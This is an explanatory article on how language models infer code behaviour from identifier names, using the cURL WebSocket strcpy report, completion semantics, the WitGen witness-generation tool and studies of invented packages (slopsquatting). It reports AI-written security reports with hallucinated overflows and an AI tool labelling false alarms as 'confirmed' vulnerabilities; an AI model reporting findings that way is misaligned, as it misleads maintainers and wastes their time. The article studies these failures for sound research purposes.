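# Identifier-name bias in language models: guessing what a function does from its name

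## What a function's name tells a reader and what it leaves open

Identifier-name bias is the tendency of a language model to judge what code does from the names in it rather than from its operations. Language models learn to continue text by training on a very large body of it, including source code, and programmers use them to write, explain and check code. Names are usually a good guide to a program's behaviour, so a model that relies on them is usually right. It can make mistakes when a name is wrong, is too vague to show what the code does, or has lost its usual meaning.

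### Functions, calls and names

A function is a named part of a program that does a particular job, and its definition is the code that does that job. In the programming language Python, a definition starts with the word `def`, followed by the function's name and, in brackets, its parameters, which are names for the values the function will receive. The official tutorial defines a function `fib(n)` that prints the Fibonacci numbers below `n`. Another part of the program runs it with a call, such as `fib(2000)`. The definition may be far from the call, often in another file or in a library, which is a collection of functions written for other programs to use. An undefined function is one that the visible code calls but whose definition the reader cannot see, though it may well exist.

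An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a function, a parameter, a variable (a stored value), a class (a template for objects) or a library. The computer needs identifiers only to connect the places where they occur. In the tutorial's example, after the line `f = fib`, the call `f(100)` prints the same numbers that `fib(100)` would. A programmer can therefore replace an identifier everywhere it occurs without changing how the program runs. This is called behaviour-preserving renaming, and researchers can use it to isolate the effect of names on a language model, because any change in the model's answer must come from the names. The new name can be anonymous, such as `func0` or `var1`, which suggests no behaviour, or misleading, which suggests behaviour the code does not have. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on renamed programs and compared the parsed structure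 of each program before and after renaming to confirm that only the names had changed.

Renaming is safe only if it reaches every use of the name, and some uses are easy to miss. Python's `getattr` function looks up part of an object from its name, given as text. In the example in Real Python's *getattr()*, `getattr(jane, "age")` returns Jane's age. If a programmer renames `age` in the class but not in the quoted text, the lookup fails. Python also allows a call such as `parrot(voltage=1000)`, so renaming the parameter `voltage` breaks every program that calls the function this way, including programs the author has never seen. A new name can also collide with an existing one. Python searches local names first and built-in names last, so a function renamed `len` would hide the built-in `len`. Shen and colleagues exclude programs in which names affect this kind of lookup or the program's interaction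 with the outside world.

### Five lines with a missing function

The following program calls an undefined function, `remove_duplicates`. The built-in `len` counts the elements of a list, and `[0]` picks out the first one.

```
items = ["pear", "apple", "pear", "Apple"]
unique = remove_duplicates(items)
print(unique[0])
print(len(unique))
print(len(items))
```

Most readers will expect the program to print `pear`, then 3, then 4. To predict this, they have to decide three things the name doesn't specify: whether the function keeps the order of the list, whether it changes the list in place or makes a copy, and which items count as equal (is "Apple" a duplicate of "apple"?). Each row below is a completion, meaning the full program with the missing code filled in.

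| What the missing code does | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a copy in the original order | pear | 3 | 4 |
| Returns a sorted copy | Apple | 3 | 4 |
| Returns a copy in the original order, ignoring capitals | pear | 2 | 4 |
| Shortens the original list and returns it | pear | 3 | 3 |
| Shortens the original list and returns nothing | error | not reached | not reached |

The second row begins with "Apple" because Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones. In the last row, the function has no `return` statement, so it returns `None`, and the program stops because `None` has no first element. A reader might claim that the program prints `pear` first, that `unique` has three elements, and that `items` still has four. Each claim is true in three of the five rows, but all three are true only in the first. The table is incomplete, since a function that keeps only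 the last copy of each item would make line 3 print `apple`.

Real tools differ in how they handle duplicates. The Python data libraries pandas and NumPy both have a function called `unique`, but the pandas version returns values in order of appearance, while NumPy's returns them sorted. According to Microsoft's *Filter for or remove duplicate values*, Excel's command for removing duplicates deletes them permanently, whereas filtering for unique values only hides them; Excel identifies duplicates by the value a cell displays, which may differ from the value it stores.

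An operation with exactly the name in the example can surprise a reader even more. The search software Elasticsearch splits text into words, or tokens, and numbers their positions. Elastic's *Remove duplicates token filter* describes a filter, `remove_duplicates`, that deletes a repeated token only when both copies have the same position, which happens when an earlier step has produced two versions of one word. The filter would leave both copies of "lazy" in "the lazy lazy dog", since they have different positions. Elastic's *Unique token filter* describes another filter that does what most people would expect of `remove_duplicates` and turns the phrase into "the lazy dog".

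`remove_duplicates` is a correct name for all five completions by the standard in *Concise and Consistent Naming* (Deißenböck and Pizka, 2005), which counts an identifier as correct if it names either the concept the code implements or a more general one. In the paper's example, a function that computes permutations can correctly be named `permutation` or `transformation`, since every permutation is a transformation, but `transformation` rules out much less. An accurate name can therefore fail to support a claim about the function's output. Shen and colleagues make the same point about code fragments in general, that names and surrounding code are evidence about what a missing function does, but the fragment alone does not establish it.

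### Why readers guess from names

Reading names takes less effort than working through code. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (2020), describe source code as two channels, one of instructions for the computer and one of names and comments for people, which the computer ignores. People use the second channel to avoid running the program in their heads. In the paper's example, anyone who recognises `quicksort` as a well-known sorting method can skip the steps, provided the name is right. Documentation would be a better source, but Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), observe that it is often missing or out of date. Identifiers are therefore the clue programmers trust most, though programmers, too, make mistakes when names are misleading.

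Names also make up much of the text in source code. Deißenböck and Pizka counted the tokens (units such as a name, a number or a bracket) in about two million lines of Java code from Eclipse, a programming tool. Identifiers were 33% of the tokens and 72% of the characters. Shape of Code's *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information* (2026), a blog post, cites a study of C programs in which identifiers were 29% of the tokens and around 40% of the characters other than spaces. Part of the difference probably comes from comments, which took up 31% of the characters in the C files and were left out of the Eclipse count. In both cases, much of the text that a system would learn from consists of words that programmers chose for other people to read.

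The theoretical case for learning from such text is the naturalness hypothesis. In 2012, Hindle, Barr and colleagues, in *On the Naturalness of Software*, argued that programming languages allow great complexity but the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so that a statistical model can predict them. They tested this with n-gram models, which estimate the next token from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

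H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of 3 bits means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely tokens. The team removed the comments from ten Java projects, trained a model on 90% of each project and tested it on the rest. The best score for English text was just under 8 bits. The Java code scored between 3 and 4 bits with the better models, and in some cases below 2.

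Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's grammar, which is much stricter than English's, could explain the whole result. They trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. The models always did worse on the other projects than on held-out parts of their own, so at least some of the regularity came from the vocabulary and habits of a particular project.

The experiment, though, measured how well a model can predict the next token, which does not show that names match behaviour. Hindle and colleagues went further only in a proposal for future work, where they suggested that the deeper properties of a program usually show up in surface signs that are easy to detect. Their example is `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that the result fits in memory. A call to it is evidence of a possible memory error, "but not conclusive proof". They called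 the general idea "a leap of faith", with some anecdotal support. Five years later, in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) restated the hypothesis as a claim about communication. They argued that because people write software partly for one another, large collections of code have statistical properties like those of ordinary language, which toolmakers can exploit. They also noted that names have no effect on what a program does.

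Name-based inference means concluding what a function does from its identifiers rather than its operations. It works because programmers generally try to choose accurate names. It fails when they chose a poor name, or when the code has changed and the name no longer fits. Deißenböck and Pizka point out that programmers alter or abandon a concept without changing all the names that refer to it, partly because they lack tools to find every such name, so even careful teams end up with outdated names.

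### How a high success rate hides the fault

Suppose a company has 1,000 functions, of which 950 do what their names suggest and 50 do not. For each function, it asks a verifier (any person, model or tool that decides whether a claim about code is true) to judge the claim "this function does what its name suggests". A verifier that reads only the names has no reason to reject any of the claims, so it accepts them all. It is right 95% of the time, but it misses all 50 faulty functions, which the check was meant to find.

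Suppose a second verifier reads the code, catches 40 of the 50 faulty functions, and wrongly rejects 60 of the 950 sound ones. It is right about 890 + 40 = 930 functions, or 93%. A manager who compares the two verifiers by overall accuracy will pick the first, which never looked at the code. A spot check can easily miss the problem. If the manager checks 20 of the first verifier's answers at random by hand, the chance that all 20 are right is a little over one in three. Adding another verifier that also reads only names is worse than useless, because the two will agree on every function and their agreement will look like confirmation.

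If someone gives all 1,000 functions misleading names without changing their behaviour, every claim becomes false and the name reader's score falls from 95% to zero. A verifier that worked from the operations would not be misled. Renaming experiments are based on this difference. Shen and colleagues argue that controlled counterexamples can expose failures that ordinary tests, whose names are mostly sensible, may miss. Such an experiment shows what a model relies on, but not how often that reliance does harm in everyday work, which depends on how common misleading names are there.

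### Absent code, contradicting code and new meanings

Relying on a name can go wrong in three situations, and the right answer differs between them.

When a function's definition is missing, as in the five-line program above, its name is evidence of what it does, and it is reasonable to use it. A careful reader would say that line 3 prints `pear` if the function keeps the original order and returns a list, and would look for the definition before saying more. It would be a mistake to report the likely behaviour as a fact about the program.

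The code may be present and contradict the name. Suppose the program begins with this definition:

```
def remove_duplicates(xs):
    return sorted(xs)
```

The function sorts the list and removes nothing, so the program prints `Apple`, 4 and 4. A reader who still answers `pear`, 3 and 4 had the information needed to answer correctly. This case is also easier to study, because a researcher can run the program and compare the model's answer with the real output.

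Or the context may have given a familiar name a new meaning. Suppose that `remove_duplicates` works as most people would expect, but the program opens with the line `len = max`. Python finds this new `len` before the built-in one, so lines 4 and 5 each print `pear`, the last item in alphabetical order, instead of a count. In nearly every other Python program `len` does count elements, but here the reader has to set that meaning aside for as long as the opening line applies.

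## A function whose code is missing: the cURL bug report

A wrong guess about `remove_duplicates` in the five-line program leads at worst to unexpected output, but guessing what other undefined functions do can determine whether a program seems to have a security hole. cURL is a program and library, written in C, for transferring data over the internet. On 28 December 2023, a user of HackerOne, a website for reporting security problems, told cURL's developers that their WebSocket code contained a buffer overflow. WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. It overflows when a program writes more into it than it can hold and overwrites the memory beyond it, which sometimes lets an attacker take control of the program.

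### The reported line

The report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024), blamed a call to `strcpy`, C's standard function for copying text. Here is the code around it, shortened and with new comments:

```
unsigned char rand[16];        /* room for 16 random bytes */
char keyval[40];               /* the buffer in question */
/* ... cURL fills rand with random bytes ... */
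result = Curl_base64_encode(rand, sizeof(rand), &randstr, &randlen);
if(result)                     /* stop if the encoder failed */
  return result;
if(randlen >= sizeof(keyval))  /* stop if the text is too long */
  return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);       /* the reported line */
```

The program makes a random 16-byte key and passes it to `Curl_base64_encode`. Base64 encodes arbitrary bytes as printable characters, four characters for every three bytes. The function returns a code for success or failure and also produces `randstr`, the address of the encoded text, and `randlen`, a number. If `randlen` is 40 or more, the program stops. Otherwise `strcpy` copies the text into `keyval`, which holds 40 bytes.

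The length check tests `randlen`, but `strcpy` doesn't use that value. It copies everything up to and including the first zero byte, which marks the end of a text in C. The check therefore protects `keyval` only if `Curl_base64_encode`, whose code is in another file, puts the zero byte where `randlen` implies.

The report did not raise this point. It warned of an overflow if the program did not check the length, but that check is right above the copy. Its steps for reproducing the problem included supplying an overlong key, which an attacker cannot do because cURL generates the key itself. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, describes reading the code three times in nineteen minutes, finding no overflow, and asking the reporter where it would happen. He closed the report the same afternoon, after "numerous hallucinations" in the replies.

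Stenberg saw signs that a language model had written the replies but was not certain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, treat the report as AI-generated. The original prompt is unpublished, but they obtained a similar report by giving the function to the language model llama3 and asking whether it had a buffer overflow.

The name `strcpy` alone may have prompted the report, since programmers know the function as a common source of overflows. In October 2025 another reporter, who disclosed using AI, flagged the same copy. This reporter calculated that the encoded key takes 25 bytes and the buffer holds 40, but still called the line vulnerable, arguing that `strcpy` is inherently unsafe.

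### What the encoder has to do

Liu and colleagues identify two assumptions that make the copy safe. The termination assumption is that `randstr` points to text that ends in a zero byte. The length assumption is that `randlen` equals the number of characters before that byte. The visible code establishes neither. Readers assume termination because C functions nearly always pass text in that form. They infer the length assumption from the names, because `randstr` and `randlen` begin alike and `str` and `len` are the usual abbreviations for "string" and "length".

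The guess is right in this case. The encoder in cURL's source code reserves (n + 2) / 3 × 4 + 1 bytes for an input of n bytes, using whole-number division. For 16 bytes, that is 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 bytes, enough for 24 characters and a zero byte. The function writes the characters, puts the zero byte after the last one, and sets the length to the number of characters written. The copy therefore fits with 15 bytes to spare.

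A different encoder would make the report true. Liu and colleagues give an example, which looks like this once its names match the fragment:

```
CURLcode Curl_base64_encode(const unsigned char *in, size_t insize,
                            char **outptr, size_t *outlen) {
  *outptr = malloc(40);
  memset(*outptr, 'A', 40);    /* forty letters, no zero byte */
  *outlen = 20;                /* a false length */
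  return CURLE_OK;
}
```

The check passes because 20 is less than 40. Then `strcpy` copies forty letters without reaching a zero byte and continues past the end of `keyval`. No sensible programmer would write this encoder, but it compiles, and nothing in the fragment rules it out. A participant in the Hacker News discussion *Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager* defended the report on similar grounds, saying that the agreement between `randlen` and `randstr` is not obvious from the code around the copy. An automatic checker might therefore reasonably flag the line, even though the report explained the problem badly.

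The real encoder also did something its name doesn't suggest. If the caller gave an input length of 0, it measured the input itself, treating it as text ending in a zero byte. In a later version, in cURL's *base64.c*, a length of 0 makes the function return success with no text. The comment above a closely related function, `curlx_base64url_encode`, still describes the old behaviour. The WebSocket code always passes 16, so the change doesn't affect it, but a reader who relied on the comment elsewhere would be wrong about code in the same file.

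### Fragments, completions and completion models

Liu and colleagues propose a definition of correctness for claims about incomplete code, which they call completion semantics. A fragment is the code that the reader can see. A completion must leave the fragment unchanged, but the formal definition doesn't require it to compile. A completion model is the set of completions that a reader is willing to consider, not a language model. One reader might consider every completion that compiles, while another might consider only those in which each function does what its documentation or name suggests.

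Their simplest example, lightly rewritten, has almost no helpful names in it:

```
int f(struct S *x) {
  int *t = x->a;
  memset(x, 0, sizeof(struct S));
  return *t;
}
```

A `struct` is a bundle of values that the program stores together, and the definition of this one is missing. The function saves the address of something called `a`, sets every byte of the bundle to zero, and returns the first number at that address. Does the function always return zero?

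If the missing definition is `struct S { int a[3]; }`, the bundle itself contains three numbers, which the function erases before returning zero. If the definition is `struct S { int *a; }`, the bundle contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. The function erases that address, but `t` still holds a copy of it and the numbers are untouched, so the result could be 7 or anything else. According to Liu and colleagues, most current language models consider the second definition, which makes "zero is not guaranteed" the correct answer.

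To state this generally, let f be the fragment, M(f) the completion model and Q a property, such as "this program can overflow a buffer". C ⊨ Q means that Q is true of the complete program C. Some properties make sense only for certain programs (a program that won't compile can't overflow anything), and dom(Q) is the set of programs to which Q applies. There are then two ways for a property to hold:

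M(f) ⊨∃ Q if and only if C ⊨ Q for some C in M(f) ∩ dom(Q)

M(f) ⊨∀ Q if and only if C ⊨ Q for every C in M(f) ∩ dom(Q)

The definitions don't specify how to establish that Q is true of a complete program. Testing, mathematical proof and careful reading would all work. Two people can disagree about a fragment without either reasoning incorrectly, because they may be considering different sets of completions.

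### Three verdicts on a claim

Liu and colleagues call a property realizable if it holds for at least one completion, locally true if it holds for all of them, and locally false if it holds for none. These labels overlap, since a property that holds for every completion normally holds for at least one. Separating the cases gives three verdicts: a claim is true for all completions, false for all completions, or dependent on the missing code, meaning true for some and false for others. (There has to be at least one completion to which the claim applies. Otherwise it counts as true for all and false for all at once.)

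The table applies the verdicts to the cURL fragment. The middle column covers any encoder that compiles, as long as the program redefines nothing and runs in a single thread (one thing at a time). The right-hand column adds the termination and length assumptions.

| Claim | Any encoder that compiles | Encoder meets both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| If the encoder returns an error, the copy does not run | true for all | true for all |
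| The copy can run when `randlen` is 50 | false for all | false for all |
| The copy can overflow `keyval` | depends on missing code | false for all |

A reader can settle the top two claims from the visible code, but the claim in the HackerOne report depends on the encoder. The fragment alone shows only that the copy is safe if the encoder ends its text with a zero byte and gives the right length. That isn't enough to conclude either "this overflows" or "this is safe".

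Claims about undefined functions will often be of this kind, because they tend to depend on details that the name leaves open, as with `remove_duplicates`. Even strong conventions have exceptions. Liu and colleagues mention `readlink`, a Unix function that looks up where a symbolic link points. It fills a buffer with text but doesn't add the usual zero byte at the end.

An "it depends" verdict is useful when the reviewer also names the condition that would settle the question, because a developer can then check it. For the cURL fragment, the developer would read the last few lines of the encoder. Without such a condition, one could object that the verdict is too easy to give, since almost any claim involving an undefined function depends on missing code if the reader considers every encoder that compiles. Liu and colleagues accept that such a broad completion model makes many bugs trivially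 possible.

A dependent verdict describes what a reader could know from the fragment, but the claim may still have a definite answer for the real program. Liu and colleagues describe the overflow report as correct under a broad enough completion model. But a security report sent to cURL is a claim about cURL, whose one encoder meets both assumptions, so the report was wrong.

Developers can also change the code so that less depends on what is missing. Stenberg (2025), in *no strcpy either*, explains why cURL stopped using `strcpy`. Over decades of editing by many people, a length check and the copy it protects can end up far apart, with code in between that makes the check useless. The replacement, `curlx_strcopy`, takes the size of the buffer and the length of the text, copies only if the text and its zero byte will fit, and adds the zero byte itself. The later WebSocket code in cURL calls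 it with `randlen` as the length. With the strange encoder above, it would copy twenty letters and a zero byte, which fit. A reader who can see the code of `curlx_strcopy` can therefore rule out an overflow of `keyval` for every encoder that compiles. The encoder could still cause a related problem if it reserved 10 bytes and gave the length as 39, because the copy would then read 29 bytes that don't belong to the text.

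Stenberg says a side benefit is that chatbots can no longer report `strcpy` in cURL's code. He calls the function a "honey pot" for invented vulnerabilities, but expects the tools to report something else instead.

### Why a guess is hard to check

A language model's answer usually leaves out the assumptions behind it. The cURL report did not describe an encoder that would cause the overflow, and someone who calls the same code safe need not mention the zero byte. Liu and colleagues treat a language model's answer as a claim about its own completion model, which is the set of completions it finds plausible given the fragment and the instructions. Nobody can observe that set directly. It depends on training, on the wording of the question and, in their account, on identifiers.

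Their example of a hidden assumption is a short function called `my_copy`, which copies `n` bytes from `src` to `dst` one at a time. It resembles the standard function `memcpy`, which requires that the two areas of memory not overlap. A language model may assume the same restriction applies to `my_copy` and find no bug. But if the developer meant to allow overlap, the function is wrong. Using it to move the first five letters of "abcdef" one place to the right produces "aaaaaa" instead of "aabcde", because each step overwrites the letter that the next step should copy. The model can see the whole function here, but not the code that calls it or what the developer intended.

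Such an answer can be wrong for several reasons. The language model may have considered the wrong completions, or misunderstood whether the question was about some completion or all of them. It may have considered the right completions but reasoned badly, which Liu and colleagues regard as hallucination in the usual sense. An attempt to reconstruct the model's assumptions afterwards can also go wrong. These errors need different remedies, since a better model won't supply a fact that was missing from the prompt.

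Showing that code has a bug also takes different evidence from showing that it is safe. "This code has a bug" means that the bug occurs in some run of some completion, so one example is enough to prove it. Liu and colleagues call such an example a witness, meaning a completion that belongs to the completion model and demonstrably has the property. "This code is safe" covers every run of every completion, so one counterexample refutes it and successful runs can't prove it, however many there are.

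Failure to find a witness therefore does not by itself prove that the bug is impossible, because the search may have been too short or in the wrong place. A person who asks a language model for a bug, gets nothing and concludes that the code is safe is drawing a conclusion about all completions from the few that the model tried.

A witness shows only that the bug is possible given what the reader could see. The real program may be one of the completions without the bug. A safety claim that holds for every completion considered also holds for the real program, provided the real program is among them. A misleading name can break that condition if it leads a reader to leave the real behaviour out of the completion model. The reader can then wrongly conclude that the program is safe, even after reasoning flawlessly about the rest.

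### Testing bug claims by writing the missing code

Liu and colleagues built a tool, WitGen, that makes a language model spell out its assumptions. It takes a code fragment and a claim, such as "this function can overflow a buffer". A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) writes the missing code and some input, then compiles and runs the result. An outside tool, such as AddressSanitizer, which detects illegal uses of memory, checks whether the claimed fault occurred. If it did not, the agent revises its code and tries again, up to a total of three rounds. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent.

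There were four groups of claims. The first was 50 real vulnerabilities from a public collection. The second was 12 false reports from a list of worthless AI-written submissions that cURL's developers keep; Liu and colleagues picked the ones that named a specific bug at a specific place. The other two groups were 15 true and 15 false claims about programs from AutoBug, an earlier set of solutions to programming puzzles in C and Python. Each of these claims was that some permitted input makes the program break its stated requirements. For each case in all four groups, the agent saw only the relevant function and a short description of the claim.

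| Claims | Number | Witness accepted | Witness unrealistic | No witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| False cURL reports | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| AutoBug, true claims | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoBug, false claims | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The WebSocket report was one of the eight cURL cases with no witness. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to accept any code that compiled and triggered the fault, it produced unrealistic witnesses for 10 of the 12 cURL reports, including the WebSocket report, and for 9 of the 15 false AutoBug claims. The changed instruction led to eight extra witnesses, so the agent was evidently applying some standard of plausibility in the main test.

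By that standard, WitGen produced a working demonstration for 58 of the 65 true claims, but also for 11 of the 27 false ones. The label "unrealistic" came from two outside sources, the cURL developers' rejection of the reports and AutoBug's original test programs. A user who didn't already know which claims were false would have seen 69 working demonstrations and no sign of which 11 to distrust.

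The proportion would be worse where false reports outnumber true ones. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counts 415 reports to cURL's reward programme, of which 64 (about 15%) were confirmed security problems. At the rates WitGen achieved on real vulnerabilities and on false cURL reports, 100 submissions in that mix would yield about 13 true demonstrations and 28 false ones. This is only a rough illustration, because twelve reports are too few for a reliable rate, and the statistical margin around 4 in 12 runs from about 10% to 65%.

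The high score on real vulnerabilities also warrants caution. Their descriptions came from published security notices and the original bug reports, which may contain strong hints. Liu and colleagues also report no comparison between the code WitGen invented and the actual missing code, so a witness could support a true claim through a fault that the real program does not have.

### What the false witnesses assumed

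Three of the rejected cURL reports show what the agent lacked. One concerned `storebuffer`, a function that writes a single character into a buffer and moves to the next position without checking for space. WitGen wrote a program that called the function twice on a one-byte buffer, and AddressSanitizer detected the overflow. cURL's developers had rejected the report because callers must first make sure there is room, a requirement that isn't clear from the name, which describes only what the function does.

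Another report described a function in cURL's cookie code that could use memory after the program had released it. This can happen if two threads run the function on the same cookies at the same time, which cURL never does. The third report described a date calculation that goes wrong if the computer stores the current time as a 65-bit number. The C standard permits this, but no modern operating system does it.

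Liu and colleagues then added the missing facts to the prompts by hand, stating that the buffer has room, that the program uses one thread, and that times are not negative. None of the 11 unrealistic witnesses remained. They see this as evidence that the original prompts allowed too many completions, and that the language model's reasoning was often sound for the completions it considered.

The test was easy to pass because adding a fact only removes completions from the completion model, so it can eliminate witnesses but never create them. The added facts also matched the reasons for rejecting each claim, and someone told that the buffer always has room can hardly demonstrate an overflow. Liu and colleagues report the added-context test only for false claims. A harder version would add the same kind of background for real vulnerabilities and count how many witnesses remained. Preferably,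 the person choosing the background would not know which claims were true.

Coding agents can now look for the missing facts by opening other files. Liu and colleagues reply that an agent still has to stop reading at some point and assume the rest. Reports to cURL have improved since 2023. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl up 2026 summary* that their quality is far higher than before and that they arrive at four to five times the 2024 rate. Disagreements still tend to arise over how other people will use the code. When the AI model Mythos examined cURL in May 2026, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the developers accepted one and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that cURL's documentation already describes.

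A larger scan by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service in November 2026 had similar results. It reported 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the developers confirmed 5 of them, while 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs and 1 had the problem backwards. Most of the reports found a real fault but overstated its severity.

### When the guesser also judges the guess

The least certain step in WitGen is deciding whether the invented code is plausible. Outside tools can confirm that a program compiles and that a buffer overflows, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent test can show whether a completion belongs to the language model's own completion model. WitGen therefore relies on the language model itself for that check.

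Liu and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-5 and the strange encoder. Asked whether the encoder was plausible, GPT-5 rejected it because it did not match how a base64 routine is "ordinarily expected to behave". Asked to write a reasonable encoder that would cause the overflow, it answered that it could not see one. They conclude that, if these answers reflect GPT-5's real assumptions, the overflow report is wrong by GPT-5's own standard. But GPT-5 had not seen the function's code, and the most obvious evidence about the function was its name. The procedure therefore judged the report by the same kind of guess it was meant to examine.

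The guess was right for cURL. Suppose, though, that another program calls an undefined function, `get_link_text`, and receives `linkstr` and `linklen`. It checks `linklen` and then copies `linkstr` with `strcpy`, just as cURL did. The missing code uses `readlink`, and its author forgot that `readlink` adds no zero byte, so the program can overflow. A language model that applied GPT-5's standard could dismiss the true definition as implausible. WitGen would then find no witness, and many users would find that reassuring.

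The 11 unrealistic witnesses show that the agent was sometimes too lenient about what is plausible. The published results do not show whether it was ever too strict. Any evidence of that would be among the 7 real vulnerabilities for which it found no witness. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to practical limits of the search and do not say whether the agent ever rejected the true behaviour because it conflicted with a name. Adding a second language model as judge, as some systems for grading claims about code do, would not help if it relied on the same names.

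An experiment could separate the two explanations. It would need real vulnerabilities caused by a missing function that does not do what its name suggests, and it would run WitGen on each fragment with the original names and again with anonymous ones. The renaming would have to include the undefined function, an external name that renaming experiments do not always change. If more witnesses appeared under anonymous names, the original names had probably kept WitGen from finding them. The same comparison on false reports would measure the drawback of renaming, which should also produce more unrealistic witnesses because it leaves more completions open. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for earlier findings that meaningful names improve a language model's analysis of code and that disguising the code makes it worse.

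A developer who has the whole program can check more simply by replacing the invented function with the real one and running the witness again. If the real `get_link_text` omits the zero byte, the overflow can still occur. With cURL's encoder, the program copies 25 bytes into the 40-byte buffer and continues normally.

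## Code written for unfamiliar and changed libraries

In the cURL case, the question was whether a call already in the code was safe. A model that writes code has to choose the calls itself, often for a library that appeared rarely or never in its training data. The library may be private to one company or may have changed since the model was trained. The model must then rely on the names in the library and the task, any documentation in the prompt, and the library's resemblance to better-known ones.

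Suppose a shop has its own Python library, `shopdata`, whose function `remove_duplicates` keeps the latest copy of a repeated order. A model that has never seen the library might write either of these lines:

```
clean = shopdata.drop_duplicates(orders)
clean = shopdata.remove_duplicates(orders)
```

The pandas library has `drop_duplicates`, but `shopdata` doesn't, so the top line stops the program with an error that gives the missing name. The bottom line runs because it calls a function that exists. But if the rest of the program assumes that this function keeps the earliest copy, as pandas does by default, the shop will get wrong order dates and no error. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of programs repaired after library updates, also distinguishes loud breakages, which raise an error, from quiet ones, in which every call succeeds but the result changes.

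### Why an invented function usually does little harm

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that programmers worry too much about invented functions. Anyone who runs the program sees the error at once and can correct the call or give the error message back to the model. Coding agents do this automatically. The greater danger is code that runs but does the wrong thing. Willison warns that good variable names and convincing comments can make such code look trustworthy, and concludes that programmers have to run and test it themselves.

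The argument depends on someone running the line that calls the invented function. If that line is in code that handles a rare error, the mistake can go unnoticed until the error occurs. Willison mentions that untested assumptions have often turned out wrong in rarely used branches.

Some invented names also produce no error when the program uses them. For example, a program might ask a web service for orders with `status=unpaid`. If the service has no `status` filter, it may return every order and a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes checks for this kind of failure, such as repeating the request with a different value. If `status=paid` returns the same orders, the service probably ignored the filter.

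### Invented packages

The most serious exception concerns packages, which are libraries that a programmer can install with one command. Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails. But anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, register one and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's advice will install the package without seeing an error. Running the code, which is Willison's remedy for invented functions, then does the damage. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

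*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist. The figure was 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

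Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. The models answered a single prompt without looking anything up, and an agent that searched the registry first could do better. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low.

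Invented packages are hard to count because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. Code that uses the package PyYAML, for example, contains the line `import yaml`, so a researcher who treats every imported name as a package name will count some correct imports as invented packages. In November 2026 Churilov removed such cases from the earlier results and checked the remaining names against the live registries. Every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth.

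All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differ by one character from a real package's name. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, which models then repeat. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but come only inside the main one. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

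Of 2,282 invented package names, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Checking that a package exists is not enough protection, because a lookalike package would pass the check. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong package names produced by small models running on a programmer's own computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

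### Private libraries with and without documentation

The obvious remedy for an unfamiliar library is to put its documentation in the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps with two public libraries too new for the models to have learned: ndonnx, for calculations on arrays (grids of numbers), and numba-cuda, for running Python code on graphics processors. Annotators wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine tests each. On average, an ndonnx task needs about five library functions and a numba-cuda task about seven. The model saw either the task alone or the task with a description of every function it required, including the parameters.

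The table shows averages for three small models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, over ten attempts at each task. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Library | Documentation | Stopped with an error | Ran but failed a test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx | none | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| ndonnx | all needed functions | 47% | 12% | 40% |
| numba-cuda | none | 76% | 12% | 12% |
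| numba-cuda | all needed functions | 68% | 13% | 19% |

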